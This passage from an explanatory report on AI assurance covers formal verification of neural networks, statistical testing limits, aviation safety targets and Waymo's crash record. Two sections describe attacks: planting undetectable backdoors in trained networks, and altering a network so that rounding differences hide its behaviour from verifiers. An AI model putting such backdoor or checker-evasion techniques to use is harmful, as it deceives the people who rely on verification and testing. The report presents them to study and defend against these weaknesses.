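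Boeing also assumed, based on official guidance, that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the crews had not done so. In Jackson's terms, Boeing's assumption was a false statement about the environment, and comparing the code with its specification could not have exposed it. The review also found that Boeing changed MCAS during development without consistently updating the safety analyses. It warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because the regulations may not cover every situation.

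Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the 737 MAX is probably a little too simple. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. In 2016 a Boeing engineer told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data was faulty, but it did not do so on either flight. Checking the product more strictly against its designers' intentions might have revealed this. Relying on one sensor was still a failure of hazard analysis and requirements, which perfect code would not have corrected.

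### Which steps fail for AI

For a learned component with a fixed use, Bloomfield and Rushby see the main difficulty in steps 6 and 7. A hospital that buys a bleed detector can complete the first five steps. It can describe its patients and scanners, identify a missed bleed as a hazard, and require a radiologist to read every scan whatever the software reports. But step 6 requires the developers to write down how the software tells blood from healthy tissue, which they cannot do, so verifiers in step 7 must rely on testing. Learned components therefore weaken the steps that aircraft engineers do best, without making requirements any easier.

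General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 harder, because their developers do not know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the firms building applications must do this work. A hospital that uses such a model to summarise patient records can describe its own environment and hazards. But it has the same problems with steps 6 and 7 as the buyer of a bleed detector, and probably has less access to the model's inner workings than the developer does. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers work through representative applications in detail. They find that even Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal for quantitative safety guarantees, explicitly addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7.

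In one common method of hazard analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that for AI, engineers may also have to ask what would happen if the output "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive".

The same report divides verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything in the implementation beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The third task is usually minor, covering things like unused functions in a software library. With a general-purpose model, it could become the largest. The hospital that wants summaries also gets a model that can write computer code, give legal advice and imitate a patient's relatives,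 and the hospital would have to show that none of these abilities can do unacceptable harm.

### Ordinary software has vague requirements too

The specification problem is not unique to AI, since neither the reactor nor MCAS involved machine learning. Jackson points out that even "flight" is hard to define for an airline's computer system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Shaw observes that real specifications are incomplete and keep changing. AI requirements differ from these in degree, in that they are often vaguer and have to cover more varied situations.

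The difference in kind is that programmers have to resolve the vagueness, well or badly, before a computer can run their code. Jackson requires a specification to reduce to rules that make the machine do something, or forbid it, under conditions the machine can evaluate from its own signals. Such a rule can be disastrously wrong, but an investigator can find it and an engineer can change it. At the reactor it was the rule to leave the settings alone, and in MCAS it was the use of one sensor. When a network misses a pedestrian, there is no such rule to find. Developers can add similar scenes to the training examples and retrain the network, but this changes many weights at once and may cause new mistakes elsewhere.

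The weights determine the output for every possible image, so they could be considered a perfectly precise specification. But, as with the bleed detectors, a proof that the program follows its weights would not show that the weights perform the intended task.

The lack of a specification comes from the task, though, not from machine learning. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no specification of a pedestrian either, although colleagues could at least read the rules and argue with them. A network trained to sort lists would have a complete specification, and a few lines of ordinary code could check every answer it gave. Developers mostly use learning for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, which is why machine learning and missing specifications usually occur together. Where a task does have a specification, a learned system's answers can be checked as strictly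 as answers from any other source, as is done with computer-checked proofs written by AI agents.

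## What can be proved about a neural network?

Engineers can prove a property of a neural network if they can state it precisely, which they can do for a few networks. The best-studied examples come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver built to check whether the networks give sensible advice.

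### The ACAS Xu networks

Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

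These networks suit proof because their inputs are the quantities that the requirements are about. Nobody can say which pixels amount to a pedestrian, but "the intruder is close and straight ahead" is just a range of distances and a range of angles. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
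| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
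| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

The last violation was a real fault. The network did not match the table it was meant to replace, and its developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rank a turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. In that case the property itself was wrong, and only people who understood the system could tell.

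None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move, which is not part of the network. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that looked for conditions under which the table's advice rules out a collision.

### Splitting into cases

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

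A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the problem. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. We want to prove that the total never exceeds 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and 2, which is true but not good enough. So we split into two cases:

1. If the first unit is on, x is positive. The second unit must then be off, and the total is x, which is at most 1.
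2. If the first unit is off, x is zero or negative. The total is −x, which is also at most 1.

Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. Fixing every unit as on or off turns a network of any size into a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and at first it allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after working on it five times. Fixing one unit often fixes others, as in the small example. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often work out the state of the rest. Even so, checking one property of one network took 50 hours.

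Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Any instance of a standard logic problem can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network, so a method that was fast on every network would show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst case. The networks that people build may be much easier to check, but this has to be tested by experiment.

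### What verifiers can handle now

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, and the ACAS Xu networks are now among its easier problems. In 2017 the verifier Reluplex needed more than four days to prove that 41 networks had the first property in the table. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

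The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it proved 1,982 properties and found violations of the other 1,182. As in the small example, α,β-CROWN computes bounds layer by layer and splits when they are too loose. The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

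The winner's 94% success rate is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because participants vote on which problems count. What can be proved depends mainly on the kind of network and how much its input may vary. The 2025 competition included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models. Each had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, while language models have billions. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the problems for these two networks, after removing the easiest ones and those where a simple attack worked. Its verifier did best on the rest, settling 62.5%. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 problems for an image network with 138 million weights, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

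One set of problems does involve text. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found violations in 647. A proof also covers untried rewordings if they fall inside the box, but nobody has proved that they do. The language model that produces the numbers is unverified. Some violations may also be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

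Verifiers can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 competing verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, Vibecheck gave none, and another verifier gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a violation. To test for false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team contributed problems with violations hidden where ordinary attacks would probably miss them. In 2025, one verifier reported 12 of these 50 properties as proved, and another reported 18.

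This is a weaker kind of proof than seL4's, which a small program checked step by step. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a verifier's answer has to trust a large, fast-changing program.

### Certified robustness

Many competition problems concern certified robustness, a guarantee that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Developers can train networks to make such guarantees easier to prove, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the answer was correct and a verifier could prove that it would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2 brightness levels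 out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it does not look inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The answer that gets the most votes wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning answer gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and every other answer gets at most p_B, then the winner cannot change within the distance

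R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the formula gives R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

This is because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winner's position on the bell curve can fall by at most d/σ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. At d = 1.16, d/σ is 2.326, which in the worst case brings both to the middle of the curve, with half the votes each. Any smaller change leaves the winner ahead, regardless of how the network works internally.

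The formula is a theorem, but its inputs are estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of overstating p_A. Even if the network gave every copy the same label, the certified distance at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9. More noise allows larger distances but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their network correctly classified 49% of test images with a certified distance of at least 0.5.

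A distance of 1.16 is very small. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their values. A typical colour image for such a network has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, a distance of 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover it. Brightening the whole image by 0.01, which few people would notice, gives a distance of 3.9.

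The guarantee rules out faint patterns that an attacker spreads over the whole image, which can fool ordinary networks completely. But *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls such threat models narrow and artificial, because real disturbances come from things like rain, fog and altered objects. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show the same street in fog. A certified answer can also be wrong. If a network misses a bleed on a head scan, the certificate shows only that it would also miss the bleed on slightly different scans.

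### Proofs and rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and even the number of images processed together.

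Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can exploit this gap. They altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the machine did the arithmetic. One version read 98.11% of test digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Another version failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, but worked normally when it received them ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks.

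Nobody would produce such a network by accident, but smaller discrepancies occur naturally. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The 2026 competition therefore ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed software version, which made the verdicts reproducible but could not show whether they would hold on other systems.

The arithmetic is an assumption that users must check, like the assumptions behind seL4's proof. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier would need to know the precision, the rounding rules and the order of operations. An aircraft maker can fix all of these for a small network on a dedicated computer. Fixing them is much harder for a cloud service that moves work between different processors and keeps changing its batch size.

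### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, makes a much more ambitious proposal, which aims to guarantee what AI systems do in the world. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, is a coauthor. The framework combines a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings (the world model), a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may also establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

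For collision avoidance, the world model might be the equations of motion for two aircraft, and the specification might be a minimum distance between them. The verifier would then have to prove that an aircraft following the advice keeps that distance, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot rule out failures nobody thought to look for, and that this is unacceptable for very capable systems that could do enormous harm. Their framework does not require anyone to understand every weight. An AI system could propose a plan or write a simple controller, and the verifier would check that plan or controller instead. AI could also help write the world model and the proofs, leaving people to review the assumptions.

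Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and only observation can show whether the symbols match the world. He thinks this gap is largest for the threats that matter most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require detailed data about the people exposed and a model of the human body far beyond present biology. He also doubts that AI will become good enough to remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous.

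Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting everything, and that the proof holds if reality stays within that range. For instance, a model of the intruder can allow every turn the aircraft could physically make, so it need not predict what the pilot will do. This is a good answer where physics sets firm limits, as it does for aircraft or power grids. For DNA or a chatbot's advice, however, a model broad enough to be safe would allow so many outcomes that hardly any useful action could be proved acceptable.

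Dickson's doubts about AI's help are now only partly justified. AI agents now write very long formal proofs in days, and one wrote most of a competitive verifier, so the verifier may well become the easiest part. But he is still right that better proofs do not show whether a model of human biology is accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a different criticism, that the framework explicitly covers only three of their eight engineering steps. The missing steps include hazard analysis and validation. Boeing could have based a valid proof on a world model in which pilots respond to MCAS at once, and both aircraft would still have crashed. The framework allows engineers to add the missing steps, so this is an objection to relying on the three parts alone. Still, "guaranteed" applies only after people have done the work that most often goes wrong.

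The largest attempt to build the necessary tools has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to develop a mathematical language for world models and proofs, train AI to use it, and try the results in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a separate organisation for the machine-learning work, because commercial AI models were improving so quickly that a specialised effort seemed less useful. It put more emphasis on the mathematical tools instead. That was a reasonable response to progress in proof-writing, but the hardest question is whether anyone can write adequate world models outside a few engineering fields, and that was left to be tested in the applications.

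### Undetectable backdoors

Guarantees of this sort may be possible for a particular system even if no method can provide them for every system, though some researchers argue that they are impossible in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but the seL4 team proved that every call to their kernel finishes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company hired to train a network could secretly add a backdoor that lets it change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In one version, the backdoor opens only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the company's secret key. The paper proves, by a security reduction, that testers who can only send inputs and read answers cannot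 find this backdoor unless they break the signature scheme.

Another version hides the backdoor even from a client who can read every weight. It applies to a simple training method that starts with a layer of random weights and never changes them. The company plants the backdoor through its choice of those weights, and to tell them from truly random ones, the client would have to solve a hard problem related to lattices.

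A sound verifier cannot certify a backdoored network as robust, because every input has a close neighbour with a different answer. If a fast, sound verifier even occasionally certified honest networks made by the same method, its verdicts would help to tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier can therefore certify almost no networks made this way, even honest ones.

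The theorem does not prove this limit for every training method. Verifiers certify many answers of the CIFAR-10 network that its developers trained for verification, and no backdoor can change those answers within the certified distance. The guarantee from randomised smoothing also holds whether or not the original network has a backdoor, because it depends only on the votes. A client could also supervise the training. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to trust a finished network from an unknown supplier because it passed tests, but it doesn't show that a useful network cannot be verified.

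### An incompleteness theorem

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a more general limit. Hasan considers records that contain an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey, and concludes that no fixed proof system can certify all compliant records above a certain Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

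The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose a proof system could prove, for some very large number n, that a particular record is compliant and has complexity above n.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the record.
3. That program is short, since it needs only the rules of the proof system and the digits of n.
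4. The record therefore has a short description after all, which contradicts what the system proved.

This argument is correct, but it shows only that the system cannot prove both facts together. Hasan's conclusion about proving compliance alone does not follow. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed command must not exceed 30, and the record contains a long sensor recording and the command 20. The proof of compliance is that 20 is less than 30. This proof works for every possible recording, however complex, and the example meets all of Hasan's assumptions. The system cannot prove that the recording is so complex, but the proof of compliance does not require it to.

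Hasan recommends that AI systems attach to each output a proof that a simple program can check. This may be good engineering where the policy is precise, but the claimed limit would not support the recommendation, because if a proof system contained no proof that an output was compliant, the AI system would have nothing to attach.

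## How much testing would show that an AI system is safe enough?

Engineers can test for a property even when nobody can prove it. The number of tests they need depends mostly on how rare failures have to be. A few thousand tests can support a claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, but aircraft makers have to justify claims that no practical number of tests can support.

### The number of tests

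If a system fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test does not affect the next, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in a thousand uses will pass 1,000 tests in a row 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 1,000 tests is weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run so long that a system as bad as p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

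(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the answer is roughly 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second | Strength of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes | weak |
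| 10^-6 | about 3 million | 35 days | modest |
| 10^-9 | about 3 billion | 95 years | strong |
| 10^-12 | about 3 trillion | 95,000 years | exceptional |

The labels in the last column come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who suggest "exceptional" for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence. They call the whole scale speculative.

If one test fails, testers can still reach the same conclusion with about 4.7/p tests in total, but only if they do not change the system. Engineers who find a dangerous fault will normally fix it, and the repaired system needs a new run of tests.

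Even the smallest number of test cases in the table can be hard to collect. To show that a bleed detector misses fewer than one bleed in a thousand, a hospital would need about 3,000 scans that show bleeding, and the software would have to catch every one. The Stockholm study found 176 bleeds in 3,902 scans, so at that rate the hospital would have to collect about 66,000 scans to find 3,000 with bleeding. The best of the three products missed 17 of the 176 bleeds, so it would have failed the test early.

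### The aviation target

In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the combined operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights averaging about 90 minutes each, which leads to the usual target of at most one such failure in 10^9 hours.

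By the formula above, engineers who relied only on testing would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a less strict rule and still arrive at 115,000 years, which is more than a century even with 1,000 copies running day and night. Their rule is that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50–50. It follows from treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. The chance of n more failure-free hours is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is very close to a half when n is large.

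Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and looked for ways around it. In their example, a system may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, a limit ten times stricter than 10^-9 failures per hour. If the system just met that limit, testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

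One possible way around the problem is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Repairs may well make software good enough, but confirming it this way would take too long.

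Faster testing is more promising. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. A program that handles one input a day has far fewer, and if each of its tests takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years.

Some AI systems resemble the slower program, since a model that advises on one patient at a time can answer test questions much faster than patients arrive. Developers can also run many copies at once, so three billion tests might be feasible. But testers must also determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. If judging each answer took a person one minute, judging three billion would take 25,000 working years.

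### How aviation reaches the target

Before relying on tests, aircraft engineers examine a system's design and construction until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this prior confidence with test results through conservative Bayesian inference, which means revising a probability in the light of evidence while assuming the worst about anything the engineers do not know. If the engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

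A simple calculation shows why. Assume a 95% chance that the system is perfect and a 5% chance that it fails at some unknown rate. The worst rate is low enough to have escaped the tests but high enough to cause trouble later, which here means about one failure every 4n hours. A system with that rate has a 78% chance of surviving n hours of tests, but only a 6% chance of surviving the tests and another 10n hours. The chance that a system which has passed the tests also survives the next 10n hours is therefore

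(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.06)/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.96.

Any other failure rate would give a better result. With less prior confidence, the same calculation gives much worse ones:

| Prior confidence that the system has no faults | Chance of another 10n hours without failure, at worst |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | no guarantee |

Engineers who start out 95% sure that a system is perfect gain little confidence when it passes its tests. A perfect system never fails, so they already expect it to survive any period with at least 95% probability. The tests are useful mainly because they could reveal that the engineers were wrong. Aviation therefore relies heavily on the quality of the analysis behind that initial confidence, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed that regulators and manufacturers can trust such analysis too much.

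Once aircraft are in service, airlines and manufacturers must also report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

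### Starting with a small fleet

Even if each hour of testing justifies confidence in ten hours of operation, engineers would need 10^8 hours of tests to support a claim about 10^9 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby instead build up to 10^9 hours by bootstrapping, using each period of safe operation to justify the next, larger one. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so engineers may need confidence for only 10^5 hours. That requires 10^4 hours of tests, which ten machines can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 10^5 hours support a claim about the next 10^6.

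Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence. The 50–50 rule shows why this condition matters. If a company lacks such reasons, completes one year without a fatal failure and then doubles its fleet, it has only about a one in three chance of completing the second year without one.

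Koopman also points out that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the risk is acceptable from the first day and that experience then lowers the estimated risk further. They compare this to the British principle that a tolerable risk should still be reduced as far as reasonably practicable. Their answer works if the engineers' confidence is justified. It is harder to accept for self-driving cars, because pedestrians share the early risk without having chosen to use the product.

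### Why learned components start with little confidence

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aircraft engineers are confident before testing because they understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a neural network's weights that well. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks help with particular properties, but few networks have properties that anyone can state so precisely.

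Developers already know that most learned components make mistakes, so there is also no point in asking how likely these components are to have no faults. That puts them in the bottom row of the table. Engineers could instead ask how likely the failure rate is to be acceptably low. But most of the evidence about a network's failure rate comes from tests, and engineers cannot count the same tests both as grounds for prior confidence and as new evidence.

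Testing alone therefore has to support most of the claim. It can do this when the claimed failure probability is 10^-3, and perhaps when it is 10^-6 if tests are cheap to run and a computer can judge the answers. Many useful products need nothing stricter, especially if a person checks their output. Tests of a learned component cannot be enough to support a claim of 10^-9.

### What the numbers depend on

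All these figures depend on three assumptions, which engineers can meet more easily for a flight computer than for an AI model.

The tests must match the operational profile, which is the range and frequency of situations in real use. If testers leave out a kind of case that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on every such case, it will fail at least 1% of the time in use, even if it has passed three billion tests. The profile can vary widely between users of one product. Epic's sepsis program, for example, needed very different alarm settings in different health systems.

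The oracle must detect failures. If it misses half of them, the number of tests needed doubles, and if it cannot detect a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

Finally, the system and its environment must stay as they were during the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that software updates, changes in the environment and new exposure to attack can break this assumption.

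Updates and attackers affect each assumption differently:

| Assumption | After a model update | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The tests match the operational profile | People may use the new version for new tasks | The attacker chooses the inputs that fail, however rare they are in ordinary use |
| The oracle recognises failures | Checks designed for the old version may overlook new kinds of mistake | The attacker looks for harmful outputs that the oracle would accept |
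| The system and the world stay the same | The system that passed the tests is no longer in use | Attackers learn and share what works, so failures can become more common although the system has not changed |

Strictly, each update sets the count of failure-free tests back to zero. With ordinary software, engineers can often reuse some of the old evidence because they can trace which functions a changed line affects. Retraining a network can change every weight, so its developers have much less basis for deciding which results still apply. They can repeat the old tests, but a version that passes them may have new faults that those tests don't detect.

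Random tests only estimate how often a system fails by accident, so they cannot show that it is safe against an attacker. Because running more of them does not solve this, testers have to search for failures as an attacker would.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has one of the largest public records of a learned system in a dangerous job. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Multiplying its published rates by the distance gives these approximate numbers:

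| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Chance could not plausibly explain either gap. Even for the serious crashes, where the numbers are small, a count of three would be unlikely if the true average were above about nine. Waymo's estimate for human drivers corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without that correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

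The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

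The injury count may also be low because many of the cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened are also down by 82%. An airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the seat, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

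Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines who caused 78 Waymo crashes that led to an injury or an opened airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, using the company's own reports to regulators. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone or something and might have been partly to blame. That car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

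### Too few miles to judge deaths

The record is much less informative about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so human drivers would have had about 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven. The fair number may be somewhat higher, because national statistics count a collision between two cars as one crash, whereas a fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, which would raise the expected number to about 5. But fatal crashes may involve fewer vehicles, and the risk on city streets differs from the national average.

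At least three people have died in crashes involving a Waymo:

- *January 2025:* *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's summary, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco.
- *September 2025:* A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was entering a parking lot. According to Understanding AI, the impact threw the rider in front of another car.
- *August 2026:* An SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into the lane of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and that police blamed nobody.

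The Dallas crash falls outside the 271.3 million miles by both date and location. That leaves two known fatal crashes to compare with an expected 2.7 to 5. A true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 could plausibly have produced two, so the count is consistent with the cars being much safer than human drivers or more dangerous. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one.

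By the formula, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate of 10 per billion miles. Waymo had driven slightly less than that, so even a perfect record would not have been enough. Showing that its cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 3 billion miles, or almost 15 years at the pace of early 2026, although the fleet is growing. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 30 billion miles. At typical driving speeds, that improvement would bring the hourly rate of fatal crashes close to the aviation target.

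Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers would. They have no driver who could drink or text, and they do not speed. With so few serious injuries, the fleet would have to fail in an unusual way to cause as many deaths as human drivers. But this reasoning assumes that crashes follow the usual pattern, and those caused by a rare software fault might not.

### What Waymo's miles leave out

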